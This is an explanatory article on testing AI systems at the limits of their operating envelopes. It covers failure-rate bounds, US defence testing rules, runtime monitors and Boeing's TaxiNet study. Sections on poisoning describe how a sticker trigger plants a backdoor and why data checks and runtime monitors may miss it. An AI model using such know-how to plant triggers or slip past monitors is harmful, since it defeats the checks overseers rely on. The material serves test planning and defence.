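# Testing learned systems at the limits of their specified operating conditions

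## What a performance envelope is and how a learned system leaves it

Testing at the limits of specified operating conditions aims to find where a system stops working as its makers promised. Engineers have long tested aircraft this way, and they now also test learned systems, such as driving software, hospital alarms and chatbots. A learned system's behaviour comes at least partly from a model trained on data, rather than entirely from rules that programmers wrote. Its makers usually state where it should work and how often it may err. A test planner chooses tests that fit the time and money available, and tries to find the conditions in which that statement is false before users do.

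A performance envelope is the range of conditions and tasks within which a system's makers state that it performs acceptably. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) gives the example of an aircraft, whose envelope might consist of a range of altitudes, a range of cruising speeds and the weather in which it may fly. A planner can chart these limits and send test pilots to the corners. Within the envelope, the aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, so good results at 5,000 and 7,000 metres are fair evidence of good performance at 6,000. Engineers know from physics where to expect exceptions, such as near the speed of sound.

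A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, also has an envelope, though it takes longer to write down. The envelope of a classifier that detects pedestrians in camera images might cover the type of camera, the distance, the light, the weather and the kinds of people in view, including children and wheelchair users. The driving industry uses the term "operational design domain" for the conditions in which an automated vehicle is designed to operate.

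A language model, which produces text in reply to text, has no instrument that shows where it is in its envelope, as an altimeter does for an aircraft. Its makers can list the tasks, subjects and languages it should handle, the maximum input length, the documents it may consult, and the questions on which it should abstain, or decline to answer. But two questions with the same meaning can differ in wording, and no agreed scale measures how far apart they are. The Department of Defense warns that in many learned models a small change in input can cause a sudden large change in output, so failures are scattered throughout the envelope as well as along its edges. Tests at the corners therefore miss many failures, and good results on two cases are weak evidence that the model will handle a case between them.

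### The bound that clean tests support

An envelope needs a quantified bound, which is a number that an error rate does not exceed, with a stated confidence and under stated conditions. The bound can also limit a deviation, such as a vehicle's distance from the middle of its lane. "At most 1% of answers are wrong" becomes a quantified bound once the confidence level and the set of questions are specified.

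The simplest bound comes from a run of tests without a single failure. Suppose a system fails on an unknown share p of its uses, and a planner draws n trials independently from those uses. Each trial succeeds with probability 1 − p, so all of them succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The larger p is, the less likely a clean run becomes. The planner looks for the value of p at which a clean run would still happen 5% of the time:

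(1 − p)^n = 0.05, and therefore p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is the 95% upper bound. If the true failure rate were any higher, more than 95% of such runs would contain at least one failure. Taking logarithms gives a simple approximation. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Doctors know this as the rule of three, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a statistical reminder for surgeons, credits it to a 1983 paper by the Canadian statistician Hanley.

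At 95% confidence, supporting a claim that a system fails at most 1% of the time takes at least 299 trials with no failures, and a claim of 1 failure in 10,000 takes 29,956, as Kaur (2026) calculates for safety tests of AI models in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*. Small runs support only much weaker claims. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, reports an upper limit of 13.9% from 0 events among 20 components. Lower confidence requires fewer trials. *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for certifying models that learn by trial and error, gives an example in which about 45 runs without a failure are enough for a bound of 5% at 90% confidence.

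A bound on the failure rate that is ten times tighter needs ten times as many trials. If an expert needs ten minutes to check each answer, 30,000 trials take 5,000 hours. A single failure during the run raises the number of trials needed to support a 1% bound from 299 to 473.

### What the bound assumes

The formula assumes independent trials, and test sets often contain fewer of those than their size suggests. Test writers tend to produce many variants of one template, and a model that handles the first variant will probably handle the rest. Kaur applies a standard correction from survey statistics. If the tests come in families of m, and results within a family have a correlation of ρ, the planner divides the number of tests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. Three hundred tests then provide roughly as much information as 88 independent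 ones, and the bound rises from 1% to above 3%. Kaur treats this as an approximation and recommends modeling the correlation itself for a published figure. Kaur also counts a hundred questions from a human tester as one trial if each question is shaped by the answer to the last.

The second assumption, which matters more here, is that the trials come from the conditions of use, in the same proportions. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, illustrates this with an imaginary classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. One tester collects 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures an accuracy of 94%. Another collects 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. In Germany, where Wiesbrock puts the ratio at about four cats to three dogs, the accuracy would be 90.7%. Either tester could have reached that figure by weighting the results for cats and dogs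 according to how common each is where the system will be used.

Weighting cannot help where the tests contain no examples. In Kaur's extreme case, all the failures lie in a region that makes up almost none of the test inputs but almost all of the inputs in use. The tests find no failures, yet the system fails nearly every time in service. A test run without failures therefore bounds the failure rate in use only if the planner adds an assumption that connects the tests to the use.

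One way to state that assumption is to put a number on the gap. Let e be the share of use that falls in conditions no test covered, and let b be the bound that the tests support for everything else. In the covered share, 1 − e, the system fails at a rate of at most b. In the uncovered share the planner has no evidence, and must allow that the system fails every time. The overall failure rate can therefore reach

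(1 − e)b + e

With b = 1% and e = 2%, this comes to 0.98% + 2%, or about 3%. Two thirds of that comes from conditions that make up 2% of use.

The formula also shows what kind of further testing helps most. Suppose the planner runs 30,000 trials without a failure instead of 300, all in the conditions already covered. The bound b falls to 0.01%, but the total falls only to 2.01%, and more trials of that kind can't bring it below 2%. If the planner instead draws 300 trials from a wider range of conditions, so that e halves to 1%, and all 300 succeed, the total is 1.99%, about the same as with 30,000 trials in the original conditions.

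This reasoning has two weak points. First, somebody has to estimate e from records of use or from judgement, which is hardest when the system is new. Second, it assumes that the system always fails outside the tested conditions, which is often too pessimistic. A planner who can argue that the system fails there at most one time in ten may replace the last term with 0.1e, which lowers the total to about 1.2%. But the one-in-ten figure is then an opinion, and the test report should label it as one.

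The total is also an upper bound, which makes it a poor forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that cautious 95% upper bounds may backfire when used in further calculations. They prefer a Bayesian estimate, which combines the test results with a prior, a statement of what the analyst believed before the test. After 300 trials without a failure, a prior that treats every failure rate as equally likely gives an expected rate of 0.33%, a third of the upper bound. Another common "neutral" choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives 0.17%. This twofold difference between supposedly neutral priors supports their case for priors that use real information, but it also shows how much the estimate depends on the analyst's choice of prior when the data contain no failures. The upper bound is the safer number for a promise to users, but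 using it to decide how many staff should stand by to correct errors would lead to overstaffing.

Bounds for parts of the envelope are looser than the bound for the whole. The rule of three also applies to subgroups, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, points out for age and sex. If 30 of the 300 clean trials took place at night, the bound for night is 9.5%, even though the overall bound is 1%.

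### Three ways out of the bounds

A learned system can exceed its stated error rate because its surroundings have changed, because somebody has tampered with it, or because it produces falsehoods even on everyday requests.

Distribution shift is a difference between the data on which people trained or tested a system and the data it meets in use. The US National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) treats it as a certainty that fielded models will meet conditions absent from their training data. Shift takes three forms:

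- The inputs change. A model sees an object that appeared nowhere in its training pictures and gives it the label of something else.
- The frequency of outcomes changes. Wiesbrock's classifier moves from a town full of cats to a town full of dogs. It recognises each animal exactly as well as before, and its accuracy falls from 94% to 86%.
- The relation between input and outcome changes. A lender's model learned which combinations of income and debt end in default. Interest rates rise, and applicants with the same figures now default more often.

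A tester may be able to detect changed inputs by comparing test data with data logged in service, even before anyone knows which outputs were right. If only the frequency of each category has changed, the tester can correct the test results by weighting them, provided there are separate results for each category and the new mix is known. A change in the relation between inputs and correct outputs doesn't show up in the inputs, so a lender, for example, discovers it only when borrowers default.

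Data poisoning is deliberate tampering with the data a system learns from or consults, in order to change its behaviour. Suppose an attacker adds pictures of stop signs with small yellow stickers to a public collection and labels them "speed limit". A model that learns from the collection may read ordinary stop signs correctly but misread any sign with a sticker. Specialists call this a backdoor, meaning planted behaviour that stays hidden until a particular input appears. An attacker can also poison a system after training by slipping a false document into the files it searches for answers.

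A hallucination is an output that presents something false, or unsupported by its sources, as established. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, asked three popular chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. Each confidently gave a different wrong expansion, one of them the name of an investment fund.

Nobody had tampered with the system in that case, and users ask that kind of question every day. Kalai and colleagues trace such errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next word across a large body of text. The model can learn spelling and grammar because their patterns recur constantly. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has seen a person's birthday once or never can only produce a plausible date. In a simplified setting, they prove that the hallucination rate after this stage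 is at least roughly the share of facts that appear exactly once in the training data. If a fifth of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training data contains no errors. Later training reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, partly because most tests give no credit for declining to answer.

*Hallucination* has several meanings, and a tester needs to choose one before counting failures. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025), the word first referred to machine translations unrelated to the original text. Researchers on automatic summaries then applied it to any passage that the source document does not support, even a true one. An output can also contradict the request. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, when asked how many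 Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in all ten attempts, though there is only one. The choice of meaning changes the upper bound on the failure rate. If 300 summaries contain no false statements but six include a true statement missing from the source, counting only falsehoods gives zero failures and a bound of 1%, while counting all unsupported statements gives six failures and a bound of about 4%.

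These routes require different work from a tester. Distribution shift is usually unintended, and a planner can prepare for it by listing the conditions of use and checking which of them the tests left out. Poisoning is deliberate, and the attacker wants the system to pass its tests. If a trigger occurs by chance in one input out of a billion, 30,000 ordinary trials will almost certainly miss it. The untested-share formula is then falsely reassuring, because it treats e as a fixed property of use when the attacker decides how often the trigger appears. Hallucination can occur on ordinary inputs, so a random sample of ordinary questions can measure it, but the answers are laborious to check because an invented answer reads much like a correct one.

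A single output can also involve more than one of these routes. For example, a user may ask a language model about an event that took place after its training ended, which is a shift, and the model may make up an answer. A poisoned document can also lead a system to state a falsehood that its source fully supports, so checking the answer against the source won't reveal the error.

### Average, worst case and rare failures

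A system's performance can be measured in several ways, and a test designed for one measure may be useless for another. Average performance is the success rate over all uses, each weighted by how often it occurs. Worst-case performance is the result under the least favourable conditions inside the envelope, however rare they are. For example, two pedestrian detectors may each miss 1% of pedestrians, but one misses people at random while the other misses everyone in fog at dusk, which makes up 1% of its use. Their average performance is the same, but the first has a worst-case miss rate of about 1% and the second has one of 100%.

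To estimate average performance, a planner needs a representative sample, or a planned set of varied conditions with the results weighted afterwards. Wiesbrock objects that combinatorial testing, in which the planner picks tests so that combinations of conditions all appear, does not produce a representative sample. A set chosen this way holds about as many long-nosed cats as short-nosed ones, whatever their real proportions. The objection is sound for estimating accuracy, but weaker for finding failures, because a random sample is likely to miss rare combinations.

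Finding a system's worst-case behaviour requires a search. According to the Department of Defense, the usual planned experiments estimate behaviour between the tested points by assuming it varies smoothly, but learned models often violate that assumption. It recommends adding tests in sequence, using each result to choose the next test, to find failures between the planned points. These failures show that a weakness exists, but not how often users will encounter it, because the tests were chosen to find failures. Dividing the number of failures by the number of tests doesn't give a meaningful estimate of the failure rate in service.

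People use a system far more often than anyone tests it, so failures too rare to show up in testing can still occur in use. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. If a system fails on average once in 10,000 uses, a run of 300 trials has a 97% chance of showing no failures. The chance of at least one failure is 63% over 10,000 uses, and the expected number of failures over a million uses is 100.

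A language model can also give different answers to the same question, so each query has its own probability of producing a bad output. Jones and colleagues distinguish three quantities: the highest of these probabilities, the share of queries whose probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance of at least one bad output across all the queries. The last can be high even when the probability for each query is very low. They estimate these quantities at large scale by sampling many outputs per query, or computing the probabilities directly, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries in the test. This method provides more information from a small test than counting failures does, but it still assumes that the queries in service resemble those in the test.

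How much evidence a clean run provides therefore depends on the failure rate that matters. Kaur calculates that a model which produces harmful output 1% of the time would pass 520 independent prompts without a failure only 0.5% of the time. At a true rate of 0.1%, it would pass 59% of the time, so a clean run is strong evidence against a 1% failure rate but almost no evidence against a 0.1% rate.

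A skilled search can be more informative than more prompts if its detection rate is known. Suppose a search exposes 90% of unsafe models and wrongly flags 10% of acceptable ones. Kaur calculates that one such search that finds nothing gives as much evidence as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harm, when testing for a harm rate of 0.1%. But a planner can learn the detection rate only by trying the search on a model already known to have the fault, and Kaur finds that laboratories almost never publish this rate.

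## The US military's rules for testing learned systems

The US Department of Defense has two main documents on testing learned systems, one for each stage of testing. Developmental testing happens while engineers are still building a system and can fix the faults they find. Operational testing comes later, in realistic conditions, and shows whether the system works for the people who will use it. *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) took effect on 9 December 2024 and sets requirements for operational testing. It also covers live fire testing, which examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do. In February 2025 the department added an advisory guidebook on developmental testing.

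The manual requires test plans to account for conditions that could push a system outside its "expected parameters and quantified bounds", such as hallucinations and data poisoning, whether malicious or accidental. Planners must therefore identify and prioritise test cases within the performance envelope. The guidebook explains why failures may be hard to find within that envelope.

### Failures between the test points

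Engineers usually test a physical system with a designed experiment. They choose the conditions to vary, called factors, and a few values of each, called levels. They test a selection of combinations and fit a curve to the results to estimate performance for the combinations they didn't test. Suppose a camera system finds 96% of vehicles at 1 kilometre, 94% at 2 kilometres and 92% at 3 kilometres. A straight line through these results predicts 95% at 1.5 kilometres. Because the results lie close to the line, the calculated margin of error is small.

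The Department of Defense points out that both the prediction and the margin depend on the system behaving smoothly. The calculation uses the scatter at the tested points to estimate the error between them. If the system fails at an untested distance of 1.4 kilometres, perhaps because a vehicle there fills an awkward number of pixels, the results won't show it, and the system will look more predictable than it is. The department gives the same warning about covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of levels of any two or three factors.

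For most learned models, according to the guidebook, no theory predicts where behavior will change sharply. With physical systems, engineers know to expect sharp changes near Mach 1, the speed of sound. Research on human users shows that two-way voice links become much less usable as the delay approaches 200 milliseconds. A planner can add tests around those values. Even when testers find the scattered regions where a learned model fails, those regions may be hard to describe to operators.

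Random tests are less likely to find a failure that depends on more factors. Suppose a failure occurs only when each of three factors falls within a particular tenth of its range. Those conditions make up a thousandth of all the conditions, so 300 random tests have a 26% chance of finding the failure at least once. With six factors, the fraction falls to a millionth and the chance to 0.03%.

The guidebook recommends testing average and worst-case performance separately, with a designed experiment for the average and a step-by-step search for the worst case. The available search tools need a simulator that the department has formally accepted as accurate enough. Researchers have used a simulator to search for failures of a Boeing network that steers taxiing aircraft. For some models, mathematical proofs can also establish an upper limit on the error.

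Testers can partly measure how far a model departs from smooth behaviour by changing the input slightly at each test point and comparing the outputs. A large jump in the output shows that estimating between points is unsafe for that model. Small changes in the output are reassuring only near the points tested, so this test doesn't replace a search.

Testers also need to know which measure the developers tried to improve. The guidebook describes a hypothetical detector of chemical attacks whose training heavily penalises missed attacks, so it learns to raise the alarm readily. Its detection rate looks excellent, but its false alarms may make it useless on a real mission.

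### Test data that developers never see

In its manual, the Department of Defense distinguishes four datasets:

- Training data teach the model. Testers may not use them to evaluate operational performance.
- Validation data come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them during training to check progress and adjust settings.
- Test data measure the finished model. They may come from the same population too, and developers and testers share them.
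- Independent test data have no examples in common with the other sets, and testers do not share them with the developers.

The training, validation and test data can all be missing the same conditions. Developers commonly create test data by setting aside 10% to 30% of the data they collect, as the Department of Defense notes in its guidebook. If they collected no pictures taken in snow, the test data won't contain any either, and a model could score 99% on the test but fail in snow.

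The independent set is meant to expose such gaps. It should represent real operations and draw on existing material, such as the scenarios that defence planners use. It must contain both familiar kinds of example and "out-of-distribution" ones, which differ from the training data. It must allow for spurious or erroneous inputs, such as readings from a broken sensor. Under the manual, the set is expected to grow over time.

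Adding new kinds of examples to a test set reduces the share of real use that goes untested. A set with many unusual inputs does not match the proportions of real use, so testers need to report results for familiar, unfamiliar and erroneous inputs separately and weight them accordingly. The set can also gradually lose its secrecy. If testers show developers the examples that a model got wrong, and the developers train on them, those examples can no longer serve as an independent test.

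### How much testing is enough

Under the Department of Defense's manual, planners decide how much to test by assessing the risks to users, the mission and the programme. They must also consider what would happen if the system made an error. The manual sets no standard number of tests.

For example, one model might sort requests for spare parts while another identifies targets. A planner might accept a failure rate of 1 in 100 for the first but require 1 in 10,000 for the second, which takes about 100 times as many trials without a failure to demonstrate. The manual gives no formula for deriving an acceptable failure rate from a risk and no rule for ordering tests. It refers readers to a more general instruction for the planning procedure.

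The manual requires test organisations to define what would make their testing adequate. It suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, and whether combinations of features that occur in operations also appear in the test data. It names several techniques, including fuzz testing, which feeds a system random and unexpected inputs, and differential testing, which compares the outputs of similar systems and treats disagreement as a sign of a fault. This guidance leaves room for judgement, which suits a department that buys very different systems, but two competent teams could follow it and produce very different plans.

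### Checking data for poisoning

The guidebook's main defence against poisoning is to check the data. The Department of Defense wants testers to help verify that the data are correct, properly labelled, sufficient and free from poisoning. It suggests using histograms, box plots and similar tools to look for outliers, redundant records and formatting errors. It also recommends a data card, a short document that records where the data came from, why and when they were collected, and how developers changed them.

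These checks could catch a careless attacker who adds thousands of strange records from an unknown source, but they are weaker against a careful one. A hundred stop signs with yellow stickers would barely change a histogram of a million road pictures, and the data card might correctly list a respected public collection as the source. When the guidebook came out, the department had issued no official guidance on how to meet its requirement to verify data for learned models.

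The Department of Defense manual requires live fire testing to include data poisoning and attempts to deceive a model or extract information from it. However, the manual defines poisoning as manipulating data used in training, validation or testing. This definition excludes false documents that an attacker adds to the files a finished system searches for answers.

Testers also need access to training data to check them. The manual tells test organisations to work with programme managers to secure this access in the contract. The guidebook says that the government sometimes cannot even query a model separately from the product that contains it. In that case, testers have to look for the typical faults of learned models by testing the whole product.

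### Runtime assurance

Because tests before fielding cannot cover everything, the manual also requires testers to support monitoring in service. This includes detecting changes in the data and being able to return to an earlier version or a safer mode. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes one such design, called runtime assurance. A learned model that performs well on average runs beside a less capable but more dependable alternative, and a monitor selects which output to use at each moment.

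Imagine a supply truck with a learned steering model and a simple fallback program that can only brake to a stop. The guidebook suggests four questions that a monitor might check, which for the truck could work as follows:

- Was the system's present state rare or unknown during training? The truck might be on a steeper slope than any in its training data.
- Is the input outside the range of the data used to develop and test the model? The camera might show a flooded road.
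- Is the output outside the range seen during training? The model might command an unusually sharp turn.
- Would a very small change in the input alter the output sharply? The monitor could change a few pixels and compare the steering commands.

Adding a monitor and a fallback creates new ways for the system to fail, which testers have to check. The monitor must detect in time when the learned model is unreliable. The switch to the fallback and back must be fast and dependable, especially when the output controls a moving machine. Testers must look for harmful interactions, such as one that makes a truck keep alternating between steering and braking. The arrangement has to work with the power and cooling available. If the fallback is a person, testers need to examine that person's attention, fatigue, response time and bias.

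The fallback must also perform well enough in the situations where the monitor calls on it. A simple model shows how much this matters. Let p be the learned model's failure rate, c the share of those failures that the monitor catches, and f the share of good outputs that it wrongly rejects. Let q be the fallback's failure rate when it is in use. The combined failure rate is

p(1 − c) + [pc + (1 − p)f]q

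Suppose the learned model fails 1% of the time, and the monitor catches 90% of the failures but rejects 5% of good outputs. If the fallback fails in 2% of the cases it receives, the combined system's failure rate is about 0.2%, a fifth of the learned model's. But the monitor tends to switch to the fallback in difficult conditions. If the fallback fails in 20% of those cases, the combined rate rises to about 1.3%, higher than the learned model's alone, and testing the fallback only in ordinary conditions would not reveal the problem.

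The monitor's checks are best suited to unfamiliar inputs. They may miss a backdoor, because the attacker has put examples of the trigger into the training data, which can make the trigger look familiar. They also offer little protection when the inputs look the same as before but the correct answers have changed. A hallucinated sentence may also go undetected because it can resemble ordinary ones.

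### What the documents leave out

The Department of Defense's manual excludes generative AI, which produces text, images and other content, and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards. It concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples labelled with the right answers, because test procedures for it are the most mature. The department says it will update the manual when procedures for the excluded kinds mature.

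This exclusion fits badly with the requirement to plan for hallucinations, which the manual defines as a fault in generated content. A team testing a chatbot can follow the requirement, but the manual does not oblige it to. The Department of Defense's guidebook describes generative AI testing as a discipline in its infancy and leaves much of the subject to future releases.

A companion volume, the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (September 2025), covers military machines that act physically and independently. Its methods include runtime assurance and automated searches for outliers and boundaries. But it doesn't fill the gap, because it excludes decision aids that do not act physically, such as a language model that advises officers at a headquarters.

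Neither the manual nor the February 2025 guidebook appears to have a newer version. *DoW Issuances*, a list from the Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since 2025), has entries up to July 2026 and still shows the manual with its original date and no changes. The department's web page *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* states that formal policy for developmental testing is "not yet available" and directs readers to the guidebook. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from the DAU, the department's school for procurement staff, runs to April 2026 and lists no later edition, but this is weak evidence on its own because the log also omits the September 2025 guidebook.

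### New models within 30 days

The department has moved to field generative AI faster, while rules for testing it remain unfinished. In an AI strategy dated 9 January, the Department of War (2026) told its digital and AI office to make the latest models deployable within 30 days of their public release. This will be a primary criterion when buying models. The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" that the department must eliminate. It also created a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive requirements that don't come from statute.

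The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires for major weapon programmes. The detailed requirements in Manual 5000.101, such as the independent test set, are mostly the department's own rules, so the board can presumably waive many of them.

The case for adopting AI faster starts with past delays. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) reports that Microsoft took 18 months to make the language model GPT-4 available in the government's top-secret cloud. Secretary Pete Hegseth, who issued the strategy, argues that military AI is a race, that new models are becoming more robust, and that operators can report problems within days. The Department of War concludes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Hegseth has also said that the department now treats barriers in testing as operational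 risks, according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*.

This argument has some merit, because testing can delay a better model, and test reports rarely count the harm from that delay. If a new model makes half as many errors as the old one, every month of delay leaves users with twice as many errors as necessary. But planners need tests to know whether the new model is better at military tasks, and it may fail where the old one worked.

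In *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System*, Kane and Chaudhry (2026) agree that the department needed to remove many barriers, but object that it has not built the capacity to evaluate what it fields. Operators may trust a fluent model too much, or stop using it after failures that nobody warned them about. The paper cites the HalluLens test, on which leading models hallucinated on roughly 27% to 85% of short factual questions. The test dates from 2025, so those rates describe older models, but the wide range supports the paper's point that reliability depends heavily on the task.

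Kane and Chaudhry report that US Central Command used the language model Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and prioritise about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of its 2026 campaign against Iran. Claude is a generative model, a type that the manual excludes.

A presidential memorandum of June 2026 repeated the one-month goal and called for reliable and controllable AI. According to Kane and Chaudhry, the memorandum did not make any office responsible for ensuring that AI meets this standard, or fund that work. They add that the department missed its own July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects, which might have provided evidence that the faster approach works.

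Whether 30 days is long enough depends on the bound that a use requires and on who checks the answers. At ten minutes per answer, one expert can check 300 answers in about a week and a half, which could be enough for a low-stakes office task. Checking 30,000 answers would take about 31 people a month. In May 2026 the department went from one to eight approved vendors on its most highly classified networks. If each vendor released a new model every three months, checking 30,000 answers per model for a single task would occupy about 83 people full time.

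The department may not always meet its target. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that ChatGPT reached the military's AI portal on 31 August 2026 "after months of security testing". But a vendor's first approval may take longer than approval of later updates, so this case doesn't show how quickly new versions will follow.

The military may be able to avoid some of the delay without dropping tests. *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends sharing simulators and writing contracts that require developers to explain how they built a system. It also suggests adapting safety rules for tests of uncrewed machines, since a failure puts fewer lives at risk.

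### A smaller test office

The office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation issued Manual 5000.101 and approves exceptions to it for the programmes the office oversees. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large staff cuts at the office. He said it had redundant and nonessential functions and that the cuts would save $300 million a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon's Independent Test Office* (2025).

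*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a Government Accountability Office audit for Congress, lists 89 authorised civilian posts at the Pentagon's testing-oversight office in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Two other sources give higher counts from before the cut. Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) gives 94 employees, and a letter from members of Congress, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives 126 authorised civilian posts. All three sources agree that the order left 30 civilian posts.

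The office also reduced the number of programmes it oversees, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number per authorised civilian post still rose, from about 3.0 before the cut to 3.8 in January 2026, using the 2025 list. GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes but left staff with more work than they could handle and without the expertise to oversee some programmes. Staff told the auditors that this increases the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortcomings. The armed services still run their own tests, and Defense One reported that former officials were less worried about safety, although they thought the office's second opinions might suffer.

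The office that oversees the military's responsible use of AI is also short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled only three of its ten authorised positions, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026). The department counted 378 uses of AI at that time, according to GAO's October 2026 audit, *Artificial Intelligence*. Outsiders also have less information. Senator Warren's office complained in its letter that the department had removed all of the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website by the end of July 2026.

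## Boeing's taxiing network: finding failures by searching a simulator

The testing of TaxiNet, an experimental system that steers a taxiing aircraft along the runway centreline, is a well-documented example of the step-by-step search that the Department of Defense recommends for finding worst-case behaviour. Boeing developed TaxiNet for a project of DARPA, the US military's research agency. A camera on the right wing photographs the runway ahead. From each picture, a neural network estimates how far the aircraft is to the left or right of the centreline and how many degrees its heading is off. A hand-written controller turns these two numbers into a steering angle. Boeing's main requirement was that the aircraft stay within 1.5 metres of the centreline.

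Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, used an automated search, which engineers call falsification, to look for conditions in which TaxiNet breaks this requirement. Boeing gave the testers at Berkeley the network without saying which images it had learned from, so they could not aim their tests at known gaps. Boeing told them how it had trained the network only after they had drawn their first conclusions. The testers then trained their own copy and repeated the experiments, in case differences between the two teams' computers had affected the results. The findings were much the same, and the published numbers come from this second round.

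### Six conditions and a score

The testers used X-Plane, a flight simulator that generated the camera images and calculated how the aircraft moved. They varied six conditions: the aircraft's distance along the runway, its distance from the centreline, its heading, cloud type, amount of rain and time of day. They had also varied a tyre mark on the runway, but dropped it because it made almost no difference.

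Each run lasted 30 seconds and received a robustness score, which measures how close the system came to breaking the requirement. For the rule that the aircraft must always stay within 1.5 metres, the score is

minimum over time of (1.5 − |deviation|)

A run in which the aircraft strays at most 1.2 metres scores 0.3 and passes, while one in which it strays as far as 4 metres scores −2.5 and fails. A search program can use the score to tell which of two passing runs came closer to failing, then try more conditions like those of that run.

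To get a wider variety of situations, the testers let the aircraft start up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. They relaxed the rule to give the aircraft ten seconds to come within 1.5 metres of the line, after which it had to stay there. The score became the same minimum taken over the last 20 seconds. A well-steered aircraft could meet this rule from any of the chosen starting positions.

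The testers then sampled over 4,000 runs at random, with times of day spread evenly between 6 am and 6 pm and no rain in two thirds of the runs. The aircraft met the relaxed requirement in 55.2% of all runs and left the runway entirely in 9.1%.

These percentages depend on the testers' mix of conditions, in which a start 8 metres from the line was as likely as a start on it. To get a failure rate for a real airport, an operator would have to weight the runs by how often their conditions occur at that airport.

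### From failures to causes

The testers plotted the score against each condition. Nearly all late-morning runs passed, but the aircraft consistently failed to follow the line in the dim light of early morning. The score was fairly steady along the runway except between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres, where the aircraft veered off completely. The airport map showed that another runway crosses this one at about 1,450 metres, and the simulated pictures showed that the centreline and edge markings were obscured there.

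The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 am, TaxiNet did much worse under dark cloud than under a clear sky, but at 2 pm it did worse under the clear sky. Glare was an unlikely cause, because the system worked very well at noon, the brightest time of day. The testers compared pictures from different hours and noticed that the aircraft's shadow entered the frame shortly after noon and moved across it during the afternoon. Clouds made the shadow much fainter.

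To check whether the shadow was the cause, the researchers fixed the aircraft's position, set the sky to clear and varied only the time of day, once with normal settings and once with the simulator's shadows switched off. Without shadows, the large afternoon swings in the score disappeared. This is much stronger evidence than the plots, which showed only that failures were correlated with clear afternoons.

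The testers also repeated the runs that had failed, using the aircraft's true position and heading in place of the network's estimates. Every run passed, so the network's estimates, not the handwritten controller, had caused all the failures.

### What retraining fixed

Fremont and colleagues retrained the network on as many pictures as Boeing had originally used, each taken under a new set of conditions drawn at random from the same mix. The new network passed 82% of about 4,000 runs and left the runway in 3.9%. Another network, trained on conditions spread evenly across the range, passed 83% and left the runway in 0.6%. The problems with early mornings and afternoon shadows disappeared.

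With about 4,000 runs per network, chance could explain the difference between 82% and 83%, but not the difference between 3.9% and 0.6%. However, each figure comes from one trained network, and training the same design again can give a different result.

Part of the improvement from 55% to 82% probably arose because the new training pictures came from the same mix of conditions as the test runs, whereas the original ones presumably did not. The 82% therefore measures performance without distribution shift, and performance could drop again at a different airport.

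Retraining did not eliminate the errors at the runway crossing. The testers trained a specialised network with half of its pictures from the stretch around the crossing, instead of a fifth, and with more from the start of the runway. The total number of pictures stayed the same, so the network had fewer from the rest of the runway. With this network, the aircraft passed 86% of runs and left the runway in 0.5%. But it still typically strayed several metres from the line near the crossing, and it did worse along the rest of the runway than with the other retrained networks.

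The testers also took the network that had passed 82% of runs and trained it further on its old pictures plus 20% more. It passed 85% of runs when the extra pictures came from the general mix, 82% when they came from a search for failures, and 73% when they showed only the crossing. Training a network on the failures already found may cause new failures elsewhere, so a team that does this needs to repeat the whole test afterwards.

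Fremont and colleagues wrote that a 14% failure rate is clearly not good enough for a safety-critical system, and that TaxiNet is a simple prototype not intended for deployment.

### What each search optimises

Random sampling was enough to find failures in the original TaxiNet because nearly half of the runs failed. Rarer failures may need a more directed search, and the right method depends on the goal. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) distinguishes finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating how often failures occur.

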